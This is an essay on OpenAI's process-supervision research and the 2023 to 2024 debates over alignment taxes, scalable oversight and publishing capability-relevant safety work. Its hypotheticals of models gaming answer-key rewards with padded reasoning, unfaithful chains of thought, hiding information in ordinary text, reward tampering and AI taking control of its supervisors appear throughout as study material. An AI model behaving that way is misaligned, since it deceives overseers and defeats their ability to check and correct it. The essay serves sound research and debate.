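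The PRM did have weaknesses that such training could exploit. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Each bag started with one ball of each of five colors, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. GPT-4 counted five ways to swap balls of the same color, out of 30 possibilities, and answered 1/6. But once Alice's ball is in the bag, Bob has two balls of that color to choose from, so the answer is 1/3. The PRM gave the faulty solution a high score. In most of the failures that Lightman and colleagues chose to show, the wrong step similarly looks reasonable on the surface. A human overseer could easily miss these mistakes too, and scalable oversight is supposed to deal with mistakes that overseers miss.

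An alignment tax also includes the cost of labeling. Outcome labels for MATH need no human work, but Lightman said in July that collecting a million step labels was so expensive that the team got only one attempt at it with GPT-4. Asked about mathematical proofs, Lightman replied that process supervision suits them well because it doesn't need a final answer, but that harder problems require graders with more expertise, who are scarcer and cost more. Lightman was interested in having GPT-4 grade steps instead, and called the results so far inconclusive. In mathematics, the tax was negative only if one leaves out the cost of labeling. The comparison would be more favorable to process supervision in a field where people also have to grade the outcomes.

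The experiment supports a fairly narrow version of the claim. It showed that people who already believed step-level supervision was safer could use it to choose among mathematical solutions without losing accuracy, but it gave doubters little reason to think the method was safer.

The limit to mathematics also mattered. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on PRM800K and confirmed that PRMs beat ORMs overall in mathematics, at least when the models only output a score, as OpenAI's had. When they trained and tested such models on questions from 14 fields, PRMs and ORMs did about equally well. When the reward models instead wrote a critique before giving a verdict, the ORM was the best of all those tested and the PRM was not competitive.

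Part of the explanation is the way a PRM combines its judgments. If a PRM wrongly rejected 2% of good steps, and a solution failed whenever any step did, a sound ten-step solution would pass about 82% of the time, but a sound fifty-step solution only about 36% of the time. Grading only up to the first mistake also gives a model no credit for noticing and correcting its own error. Lee and colleagues also blamed errors in their step labels, which came from a language model because expert graders in so many fields would have been expensive. Careful human labels might therefore still help in law or medicine, but the results suggest that a developer who doesn't pay for them can't count on a negative alignment tax outside mathematics.

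OpenAI presented the work partly as a way to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, and called reducing them a critical step toward aligned AI. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, told *CNBC* in comments that EPIC (2023) reposted that he doubted the result alone would do much about misinformation and wrong answers once people were using the models "in the wild".

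In his talk, Lightman introduced the work as coming from MathGen, a team that was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems and hoped they might one day solve unsolved ones. Alignment came up near the end, as an implication of the project. This makes it harder to describe the capability gain as an accidental side effect. It doesn't settle whether the research was useful for safety, since a method can help with oversight whatever its inventors intended.

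### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI published a good deal more than the paper.

| Part of the project | Released | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | All 1,085,590 step labels, on 101,599 solutions, with the instructions for labelers | Nothing substantial |
| Evaluation | The list of 500 test problems, the program that checks answers, and up to 1,860 solutions per problem with scores from both reward models | Nothing substantial |
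| Models | A description of how the team trained them | The base GPT-4 model, the generator, the PRM, the ORM and the small models |
| Other training data | A breakdown of MathMix by type | MathMix itself and the ORM's training solutions |

The 800,000 in the dataset's name is the number of labels left after OpenAI removed the quality-control questions and the labels from tasks that people couldn't finish. These labels cover about 75,000 solutions.

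Outsiders could therefore check OpenAI's headline numbers from the scored solutions, but they couldn't use its PRMs and would have to train their own from another base model. Lee and colleagues did this in 2025 with two much smaller open models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters). Because they had the labels, they didn't need to recruit graders, which was the barrier to entry OpenAI had said it wanted to remove. OpenAI's paper also gave practical advice that could save a competitor time, such as generating whole solutions before labeling them, concentrating on convincing mistakes, and keeping learning rates low when training a PRM.

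OpenAI gave somewhat different reasons for the release to different audiences. Lightman and colleagues hoped it would encourage research on alignment. In the talk on OpenAI's forum, Lightman hoped it would encourage research into "how to build powerful PRMs".

Outsiders could see much less of what OpenAI did with the work internally. Labeling was under way by January 2023, so the company had at least a four-month head start on anyone who relied on the public data. Winters thought it mattered whether OpenAI would build the findings into its products, and saw "fairly serious questions" about what it was willing to release if it didn't. People worried about capabilities had the opposite concern, that OpenAI *would* use the PRM to train stronger models. OpenAI did not state its plans in the announcement.

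## June to August 2023: was the result about safety at all?

OpenAI presented its result as good news for alignment, but few alignment researchers responded to it directly. On LessWrong, a forum where many of them post, someone shared an excerpt from the announcement with links to the paper and a prediction market. The post drew three short comments, none of them enthusiastic. The longer arguments that summer were about related subjects, mainly OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research and a stricter form of process supervision than OpenAI had tested.

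One commenter, who had read only the excerpt, found it hard to tell how much OpenAI was "alignment washing", or passing off ordinary capabilities work as safety work. The commenter asked what an unaligned chain of thought would look like and what alignment means for a model that solves math problems, but nobody in the thread answered.

OpenAI seems to have used "aligned chain of thought" to mean one that follows a process people approve of. By that standard, a model that confuses squaring with doubling is unaligned, though most people would just call it wrong. "Unaligned" fits better when a model earns its reward in a way people would object to. Suppose a model has learned that competition answers are often small whole numbers. It guesses 12, then writes a long calculation that ends in 12 but has a gap in the middle. If 12 is right, grading against an answer key rewards both the guess and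 the padding that hides it, while a careful reader might notice the gap. Catching this would be a safety benefit, but OpenAI didn't look for it. Its labelers had no separate label for a step that seemed designed to fool them.

Another commenter found some of the arguments for a negative alignment tax compelling, but said the experiments were about improving or eliciting capabilities and related to safety only by analogy. That is a fair description, since OpenAI counted correct final answers. The analogy could still be useful, because nobody in 2023 could test the oversight of superhuman AI directly and researchers needed a stand-in. But in a good stand-in, the graders would know less than the model, as in Bowman and colleagues' example of people with no medical training supervising a model's medical advice. OpenAI's graders, by contrast, were mathematics and physics PhD students who could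 see the correct answer.

The remaining commenter was sarcastically "shocked" that better training data, made with more human effort, had produced a better result. The result wasn't quite that obvious, because DeepMind had found no gain in accuracy the year before. Still, if the extra information in the labels explains the gain, any developer who wanted a model to be better at mathematics had a reason to buy step labels, whether or not they cared about safety.

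A week or so after the release, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in the newsletter *AI #15*, wrote that the line between capabilities and alignment was getting "quite porous", because alignment work helps companies deploy their systems or make them more capable. He was writing about AI in general, not about OpenAI's paper. He thought companies were investing too little in alignment even if they cared only about short-term profit, but he expected most if not all existing techniques to fail on AI smarter than people. If he is right, a method can make today's models safer and more useful but do little to help align AI smarter than people, the problem that worries alignment researchers most, except perhaps by suggesting better methods.

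### Would human approval hold AI back?

The LessWrong commenters doubted that the work was about safety. The journalist Jeremy Kahn made the opposite complaint in *Fortune* (2023), arguing that step-by-step feedback might make AI safer but would also make it less original. He expected it to produce systems that were "well-aligned, but incapable of genius".

The main example was move 37, AlphaGo's apparent blunder against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play the move at less than one in ten thousand. According to Kahn, AlphaGo could find such moves because it was rewarded only for winning, and nobody had graded its individual moves. A human expert grading move 37 "almost certainly would have given" it a thumbs down.

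Kahn mistakenly described OpenAI as having used RLHF on each step of a model's reasoning. OpenAI had only trained a reward model to choose among finished solutions. A reward model used that way might fail to select a brilliant solution, but it doesn't stop the model generating the solutions from writing one.

The objection also applies less to mathematics than to Go. A reader can check that a surprising step in a proof follows from the previous ones without seeing where it leads. OpenAI's scoring counted acceptable steps as correct even if they made no progress. In Go, a move is good only if it helps to win, so a human judge has to guess. Long-range planning and research strategy, the tasks for which Ought most wanted process supervision, are more like Go in this respect.

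AlphaGo's training suggests a compromise. It first imitated the games of strong human players, which Uesato and colleagues would count as process supervision, and then learned from winning and losing. Developers could likewise start a model on human-approved steps and later give results priority over graders' judgments. But the more weight they give to results, the more they bring back the incentive to game them, which process supervision was supposed to remove.

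Kahn raised two other doubts about the safety benefit. The first was that grading steps might fix only errors of logic, and not the invented quotations and citations that made chatbots unreliable for businesses. This seems right for a reward model that only reads the text, since a fake citation can look just like a real one. The second came from a paper by researchers at Hebrew University and AI21 Labs, who said they had proved that for any behavior a model is capable of, however unlikely, some prompt will bring it out. Training that makes bad behavior rarer but doesn't eliminate it would then offer no security against hostile users. The researchers were writing about alignment methods such as RLHF, but the point would apply equally to a model trained on step labels.

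### Leike's more cautious claim

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, led OpenAI's alignment work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It aimed to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human, and then have it work on aligning superintelligence.

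Interviewing Leike that month for *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan suggested that such a system would have to be creative and good at planning toward goals, which might already make it dangerous. Leike answered that it wouldn't need long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to do next, and combine the results. Leike cited the mathematics paper as an example of this step-by-step approach, saying that feedback on every step had turned out to be "much more effective" because it gave the AI system more detailed information to learn from. But Leike said it was "very unclear" whether this method would compete in the long run with end-to-end reinforcement learning on correct solutions.

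In OpenAI's main experiment, only the reward model had learned more effectively. Leike was also extending the result to a different kind of supervision. Leike suggested that when an AI proposes a research direction, a person could reward it for a direction that looks better than any they would have thought of, without waiting to see how the project turns out. This is process supervision in Christiano's sense, where rewards don't depend on consequences. The mathematics result is weak evidence for it, because someone can usually tell by reading a step in algebra whether it is right, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was any good.

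Leike's view of the alignment tax also differed from the one OpenAI had published. Leike accepted that training a system on separate small tasks might amount to "sandbagging the model capabilities a whole bunch", but didn't think this mattered much for the new team's purpose. A company can't easily sell a chatbot that is more aligned but much less capable than its rivals, but an automated alignment researcher doesn't have to compete in a market. It only has to be useful to the people who run it, whose alternative is to hire more humans.

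These positions are compatible, because the announcement was about mathematics in 2023 and Leike was discussing the long run. But they give different reasons for hope. If the alignment tax is negative, competitors will adopt the method out of self-interest. If it is positive, a laboratory has to use a weaker system for alignment research, while the laboratory or a rival may still use end-to-end training for everything else. The AI system doing alignment research might then be safe while the products are not. That system would also face some competitive pressure, since it has to solve the alignment of stronger systems before someone builds them.

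On the second problem, Leike argued that automation would help alignment more than capabilities. Far more people work on capabilities, so equal help for both groups would make a bigger difference to the smaller one. The argument depends on what equal help means. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 2,000 capabilities researchers. If AI does the work of 2,000 extra people for each group, alignment research speeds up 21-fold and capabilities research twofold. But if AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, capabilities research keeps its lead of 20 to 1.

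Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), praised OpenAI's commitment but worried that the plan was "capabilities in disguise", whether or not anyone intended it. An AI that can do alignment research at a human level can probably do capabilities research too. This was the same suspicion of "alignment washing", now applied to OpenAI's whole alignment program by someone who had read the plan closely.

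Leike also answered questions on LessWrong under a link to the Superalignment announcement. These replies suggest that step-level supervision wasn't central to the plan. Leike expected that closely supervising a system's whole process would make the system somewhat less competitive and might take much more human time. Leike was more hopeful about having AI systems help people evaluate other systems' outputs.

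### How large the tax could become

Paul Christiano and Steven Byrnes also expected the tax on process supervision to grow, though neither was discussing OpenAI's paper. Christiano was comparing ways to supervise AI research assistants in the same LessWrong discussion, which Mowshowitz reprinted with commentary. Byrnes was criticizing Holden Karnofsky's version of process supervision, in which an AI can think in private but learns only from people's opinions of what it proposes to do. All of them thought the tax was low in 2023, at least in some areas.

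| | Tax in 2023 | Tax for much more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | Negative, at least in mathematics | No forecast |
| Leike | Step feedback "much more effective" in mathematics | "Very unclear" |
| Christiano | Close to zero in most domains | Could grow quickly |
| Byrnes | Possibly zero or negative | Very large, perhaps infinite |

Christiano thought that judging an AI's proposals in advance makes it less competitive, but that judging its outcomes instead rewards a capable AI for seizing control of whatever measures them. He thought neither problem was serious yet, and that AI might do a huge amount of research before takeover became a significant risk.

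Christiano added that a large tax is a danger sign. If judging proposals works much worse than judging results, the model must understand things about the world that its overseers don't, which makes it easier for the model to deceive them. By the same logic, a low tax partly means that people still understand the task. OpenAI's graders did understand it, so the negative tax there is weak evidence about what happens once a model knows more than its graders.

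Christiano expected that developers would in practice mix the two kinds of supervision and adjust the balance as they learned which risks were real. Mowshowitz objected that this works only if developers can survive their mistakes, and that their techniques might stop working just when AI becomes dangerous. He was less worried about the tax itself. He thought that requiring a supervisor to understand everything would be hugely expensive, but that employers already impose this requirement on their human staff and may lose most of the potential productivity of many of their most capable people.

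Byrnes replied that no manager supervises anyone the way Karnofsky's proposal requires. Even a lazy employee, he argued, cares a little about next week's meeting. Under Karnofsky's scheme, the AI cares only about how its next proposal would look to an auditor, not about what happens once someone carries it out. Another reader suggested that the supervision might be more like checking the working on a math test. That describes OpenAI's experiment well, but not the projects Byrnes had in mind.

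Byrnes imagined an AI whose job is to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensors used in some self-driving cars. It thinks for a while, proposes a step, thinks again and proposes another. People audit a random sample of the proposals without carrying them out, and the AI learns from their verdicts. Byrnes gave three reasons why it would get little done:

- **The auditor lacks context.** An AI that is designing an airplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To know whether this matters, the auditor would need to understand much of the design work so far.
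- **The auditor can't tell what the AI knows.** The lidar AI might ask to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. People can judge whether the document would help someone who was unsure, but not whether the AI really is, and it learns to say whatever sounds best.
- **The auditor rejects good ideas that people can't understand.** Byrnes used Kahn's example, move 37.

The first reason is the most damaging. Byrnes argued that because the AI doesn't care whether the project succeeds, the audit has to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a thousand or a million that look similar. If one proposal in a thousand is useful and an auditor wrongly approves only 1% of the useless ones, the auditor will still approve about ten useless proposals along with the good one. If only one in a million is useful, the auditor will approve about 10,000 useless ones.

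That calculation is less worrying if the AI starts out with sensible ideas. A language model trained on human writing would mostly suggest what a person might suggest, so the audit would only need to improve on those suggestions. Byrnes's argument assumed that advanced AI would learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime, and Byrnes warned that it might not apply to AI built from language models.

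It also assumes that the AI does a lot of its thinking in private. OpenAI's labelers read every line up to the first mistake, so they had most of the context they needed. Byrnes agreed that restricting private thinking would make a sudden betrayal less likely, but doubted that an AI restricted this way could do much useful work.

More generally, Leike thought supervisors could keep up because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. His essay making this case, which Mowshowitz discussed, gave examples from sports, consumer products and academic research. Mowshowitz answered that evaluation is easy mainly in the cases nobody worries about. For instance, it may be harder to judge Twitter's effects on society than it was to build Twitter. By one of Leike's own figures, reviewers agree on whether to accept a research paper 77% of the time. When two reviewers disagree, one must be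 wrong, so at least about 11% of their verdicts are mistaken. Graders can teach a model to do better work than they could do themselves, but only on tasks where they can recognize good work.

Byrnes and Karnofsky argued more about safety than about the tax. Byrnes agreed that Karnofsky's method would solve one problem, in which an AI gains a little money or influence unnoticed, scores better as a result, and so learns to seek more. But Byrnes thought the AI might still develop long-term goals, because it has to predict consequences to predict what auditors will approve, and it may come to care about those consequences. Karnofsky answered that the method was never supposed to rule out dangerous planning. The hope was only that if people don't reinforce bad behavior, "there's a chance we won't get it".

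That is much less than OpenAI's phrase "inherently safer" might suggest, and the disagreement was about a kind of training that OpenAI hadn't tried.

### Gwern's three-way trade-off

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, challenged the assumption that people could rely on what a model writes. In a comment on LessWrong, Gwern described "process supervision" as a new name for older proposals to make AI safe by reading its inner monologue, and argued that developers can have only two of three things:

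- superhuman ability at a task
- transcripts that accurately record how the model did it
- transcripts that people can read and understand

A model could be capable and record its thinking accurately, but in a form nobody can fully follow. It could record its thinking accurately and readably, but reason only at a human level, mistakes included. Or it could be superhuman and give explanations that people understand but that don't match what it actually thought. Grading steps doesn't rule out the last case or stop a model from hiding information in text that looks ordinary.

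Gwern's main example was the chess endgame database, which lists the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. For many positions, there is no short explanation of why a move is best. A commentator can say that the rook needs to get into play, but that only vaguely summarizes an enormous calculation. Gwern also noted that as Go programs improved, they chose the same moves as human experts more often at first, then less often once they had overtaken the experts. By this argument, human-approved reasoning should be expected to give good results below the human level, and those results give no assurance about what happens above it.

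The example is extreme. Many hard problems have solutions that are difficult to find but easy enough to follow, including most of the mathematics that people have proved so far. An AI could also be superhuman by taking thousands of ordinary steps very quickly, each of which a person could check. Gwern's trade-off applies most strongly when a problem has no solution that people can follow, or when the solution has too many steps for anyone to read.

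One reader agreed that the trade-off existed but thought safety researchers could accept it. The reader suggested that they give up superhuman ability for now and use a human-level AI with honest, readable reasoning to do a great deal of safety research. This resembles Leike's argument that an alignment researcher can tolerate an alignment tax.

Evidence at the time suggested that settling for less capable AI wouldn't be enough. In June, Mowshowitz reported on a paper that found a model's chain of thought often doesn't reflect its actual reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that this would cancel potential safety gains. The models of 2023 were far from superhuman at most tasks, so developers had apparently given up the first of Gwern's three things without getting the second.

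Whether a written solution reflects the model's actual reasoning hardly matters for solving mathematics problems, because a proof is valid however the model came up with it, but it matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to know what the model is trying to do. OpenAI's step labels gave no direct information about that, because the graders saw only the written solution and not what had happened inside the model.

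## 2022 to 2024: the arguments for and against publishing such results

Someone could agree that step-level supervision was useful for safety and still think OpenAI should not have published the result. Alignment researchers had been arguing for some time about whether to publish work that also makes AI more capable. They discussed RLHF, language-model agents (programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a longer task) and alignment research in general. None of them discussed OpenAI's paper, which came out after two of the main arguments were made. Any conclusion about the paper drawn from their arguments is therefore an inference that they might have rejected.

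### Research that extra people can't speed up

Researchers sometimes defend work that advances capabilities by saying that it advances alignment more. Soares (2022) rejected that defense in *A note about differential technological development*, using a toy model. In the model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, or AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 go to four problems that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them.

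The four problems take 25 years to solve, so if AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. Now suppose a project completes all 900 of the separable person-years but brings AGI two years closer. AGI then arrives in 24 years, before anyone can align it, even though the project looks like a very good trade when counted in person-years.

Soares expected the slow part to be theory, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. Physics and mathematics have often needed a new generation of researchers, who learn the field through flawed concepts and then see past them. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

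Soares didn't apply the model to step labels, but producing them seems to be the kind of work that more resources can speed up, since OpenAI's main obstacle was finding and paying graders. Releasing the labels saved other researchers a lot of labor. In this model, however, a shortage of such labor never limited alignment progress, so the release did harm if it brought AGI closer, even if it helped alignment more than capabilities.

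The harm depends on how much closer a paper brings AGI. The toy model has a year to spare, so a paper that brings AGI forward by one week does no damage there. But nobody knows the actual dates. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any week of a 20-year period, and the theoretical work will be finished at some point during that period. Bringing AGI forward by a week then lowers the chance of finishing the work in time by about 1 in 1,040, or 0.1 percentage points. This reduction is small, but the safety benefit of a single paper is probably small too.

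One reader of Soares's note asked for numbers of this sort, because almost everything people do somewhat affects when AGI arrives, and other effects may be larger. The reader cared most about the time between when people roughly understand what AGI will consist of and when strongly superhuman AI arrives, and guessed that each doubling of that time was worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Someone replied that developers will probably build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of, which would leave no such period to lengthen.

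Another reader asked whether building AGI also takes a long sequence of steps that extra people can't speed up. If it does, capabilities work that many people can do in parallel wouldn't bring AGI much closer. This would be a reason to publish step labels, which are as easy to buy for capabilities research as for alignment. But the reader suspected Soares would say that AGI takes few or no such steps, and that developers can build it mostly by scaling up current methods.

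AI might also do the slow work itself, as Leike hoped. The 25 years in the toy model are years of human thinking, and a system that thought ten times as fast might need two and a half. Soares had considered a related argument, that many more people will work on alignment once dangerous AI is close, and answered that they would have too little time left to do the slow part. This is a good answer if there are only more researchers, but it is weaker if the researchers also think faster. Using AI would still leave the problem of trusting it to do the work.

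The question closest to OpenAI's paper came from a reader who asked about experiments on scalable oversight. The reader pointed out that many of these methods improve capabilities if they work well, and was unsure how to judge them because some alignment plans depend on them, while they leave less time for others. *A note about differential technological development* doesn't settle the question. The lost time matters less to someone who thinks scalable oversight is the approach most likely to succeed.

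*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* criticized scalable oversight more for relying on a circular argument than for speeding up AI progress. The argument is that a system is safe because the AI assistant that helped people supervise it was safe, but nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant. OpenAI's experiment mostly avoids this problem because people graded the steps. The problem would return if developers replaced the graders with a model, which Lightman was already interested in doing.

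### The case for keeping research private

Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, asked alignment researchers to share ideas about AI only in private, with trusted colleagues. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act. The post appeared in May, a year after OpenAI's paper. Its main target was "prosaic" research, which studies existing kinds of AI and includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

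Leake argued that building an aligned superintelligence is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people and money are going into the easier task. When a result is useful to both groups, the larger one benefits more. Leake therefore wanted researchers to ask whether a result helps alignment *more than* capabilities, and thought it almost never does. This test is in one way more lenient than Soares's, because Soares thought that even work that passed it could do harm.

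Leake also argued that an idea already being public doesn't excuse spreading it further. Attention is a matter of degree, in Leake's view, and if a ship has 85% sailed, people shouldn't help it get to 87%. By that standard, OpenAI's paper drew a good deal more attention to the idea, even though Ought and DeepMind had already made it public.

The advice doesn't fit OpenAI's researchers well, though. OpenAI was Leake's example of a company that would use an interpretability insight to build dangerous AI faster. Secrecy can't stop a company from using its own discovery, so someone who shared Leake's fears would have wanted the team not to run the experiment at all.

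Most of the prominent replies disagreed with Leake. Leo Gao wrote that it is hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities much, and even harder to persuade anyone of it. Gao argued that the field has too many ideas, so people ignore most of them until they see strong evidence or a respected researcher endorses them, and that the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct.

Gao's argument is a good defense of posting speculative ideas on a forum. Applied to OpenAI's paper, which Gao wasn't discussing, it counts against publishing, because well-known researchers at a leading laboratory had tested an existing idea on GPT-4, found that it worked, and explained how to do it. A commenter who strongly agreed with Gao made a similar exception, asking anyone who finds a trick that makes training cheaper or better, and confirms it in small or medium-sized experiments, to think again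 before publishing.

Another commenter argued that at least ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety, so if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by less than 10%, assuming equal talent. Their accidental contribution to capabilities should be smaller still. If a ban on publishing slowed safety research by half, safety would lose far more than it gained.

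The weak point is the word "accidental". An average is a poor guide to rare, large effects, and someone replied that RLHF had turned OpenAI's "weird text predictors" into a generally useful product. The estimate also covers a ban on publishing everything, but OpenAI could have held back one dataset without slowing the rest of alignment research very much.

Critics also thought secrecy would make safety research worse. Researchers who can't show their work find it harder to notice their mistakes, and alignment has few standard tests that would reveal them. One commenter worried about losing the support of academics, which had been important for policy. Another asked which research should stay unpublished, and whether Alan Turing and Charles Babbage should have published theirs. Leake later explained that the aim was to make people weigh the downsides instead of publishing by default, a position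 much easier to defend than the one the title suggests.

### RLHF and the success of ChatGPT

People often cited RLHF as an example because safety researchers had helped develop it and OpenAI had used it in ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method from 2017 to 2020.

According to Christiano, most of the researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problem that people may misjudge what an AI has done. Making the basic method work allowed researchers to study how it fails and gave them practical experience they would need for more ambitious methods. Otherwise, alignment researchers would have avoided anything useful and had no idea how to put their theories into practice.

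The same defense could apply to OpenAI's step labels, although Christiano didn't make it there. The experiment showed that people could grade steps on a large scale, and it produced convincing wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly, such as the one about Alice and Bob's colored balls. OpenAI released the scored solutions, so outsiders could look for more such failures.

But Christiano didn't think that improving RLHF automatically counted as alignment research. He wanted each project to address an important way AI might fail. For example, he favored training AI to answer more correctly where people can't easily judge the result and no other feedback on the final outcome is available. OpenAI's experiment met neither condition, since the graders could judge the steps and the problems had an answer key. By this standard, its value depends on whether the method also works in harder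 cases.

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would adopt RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

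Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the chatbot had started a race between Google and Microsoft. His best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research.

Christiano answered that OpenAI had improved the underlying model a good deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was easy to use, and that the public hadn't realized how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He complained that crediting every plausible cause, including good chips and decisions at Google, with such a large effect would add up to far more than the total change in investment.

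Habryka then showed how the $10 billion figure could be reasonable:

- Total AI investment in 2023 was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion, on a broad definition that included internal spending at large companies.
- That total might vary by about 50% from year to year, and about half of the variation might depend on how well AI products did. This gives $50 billion to $125 billion.
- ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion, which Habryka considered plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

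Christiano was willing to accept the figure under such a broad definition. Ten billion dollars would raise total investment by 2% to 5%, which he guessed would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought this money was more likely than most AI investment to go to companies aiming directly at AGI, so he weighted it three to five times as heavily. After adding the effects of a possible race, he estimated that AGI would arrive 8 to 16 weeks sooner.

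| Who made the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2% to 5% rise in total AI investment | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effects on investment and competition | 8 to 16 weeks |

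These are guesses about different things, and the last two rows are about ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead, which would make RLHF's share small.

A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as evidence that a company couldn't build a viable product by imitation alone. Another commenter blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that better models trained without RLHF did not. They discussed a bet, but one badly behaved chatbot couldn't show how well a careful team would have done without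 RLHF.

An estimate for step-level supervision would need similar inputs. Suppose a reasoning product brings AGI forward by four weeks, step labels account for a tenth of its success, and other people would have supplied half of that contribution anyway. Step labels then bring AGI forward by 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2 weeks, or about a day and a half. These numbers are invented, and changing any of them by a factor of ten changes the answer by the same factor. The example mainly shows that someone can be very worried about a product and still think one of its ingredients did little harm.

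The ChatGPT dispute is also a poor guide to the effects of *publishing*. OpenAI had helped to develop RLHF and then used it in its own product, so keeping the research secret wouldn't have prevented ChatGPT. Christiano and colleagues published their first RLHF results in 2017, but Habryka said that by the time of ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, had set up its own RLHF system. If that is right, five years of publication spread the method quite slowly, and a successful product was much more effective at spreading it.

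### Either inevitable or harmful?

A commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF was neutral if other people would have developed the technique anyway, and otherwise harmful because it made AI more capable.

Christiano rejected both halves of this argument. He thought an inevitable discovery still makes a difference if it comes sooner or in a different form, and that this is the main effect anyone has in science and engineering. If the discovery wasn't inevitable, he thought the capability gain was a real downside, which people have to weigh against the benefits.

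*Differential technological development* quotes a similar point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Even if people will eventually develop every important technology, it matters when they do it, who they are and in what circumstances they work. A safety-minded team might build RLHF in a way that makes its failures easier to study. The equivalent for OpenAI's paper is the release of the labels and the scored solutions, whereas a company interested only in mathematical performance might have collected the same labels and published nothing.

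The same commenter compared some of the research Christiano wanted to do with gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano planned to create small examples of AI systems that behave well until they can overpower their supervisors. He thought weak systems with weak supervisors posed little danger. But he accepted that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, because they are attached to it and because those who choose risky work are often the least worried about it. He was therefore open to outside oversight. Such oversight would also be a sensible precaution when a laboratory decides whether to release its own dataset, since the laboratory may be biased too. OpenAI, for example, had commercial and scientific reasons to think well of process supervision.

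Another reader used an example to argue that realistic safety experiments tend to advance capabilities. Alice trains an AI agent that learns to tamper with the program that rewards it. She fixes this by punishing the agent whenever it gets close to tampering. Bob objects that future systems will explore more widely and learn things that don't look dangerous until they combine them. So they reward the agent for exploring. It behaves well for a long time, then suddenly tampers with the program and earns a very high reward. This demonstrates the danger better, but it may also show that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable.

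A step-level supervision experiment gives more convincing evidence about supervising advanced AI when the model is strong and the problems are hard. A good result under those conditions is also most useful to people building stronger models.

### Christiano's overhang calculation

Christiano returned to the subject in July 2023, two months after OpenAI's paper, arguing that ARC Evals should share more of what it learned. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, was testing whether language-model agents could do dangerous things. To the objection that sharing more would help people build better agents, Christiano replied that speeding up agents might do no net harm, partly because of an overhang, a gain in capability that developers could get quickly once they tried.

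He argued that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning them into agents, and agents were important to overall performance, a small extra investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. It might be better to have that improvement early, when AI was weaker, so that fewer easy gains would be left for later.

Suppose that better agents speed up AI progress by one day now. Christiano guessed that this would slow later progress by half a day, because developers would already have made some of the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of safety work is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems themselves. In units of one present day:

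net effect = (days given back later × value of a later day) − 1

With his numbers this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the speed-up is neither good nor bad. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days for the time given back, and the answer changes a lot over that range.

| Days given back later | Their value in present days | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.8 |

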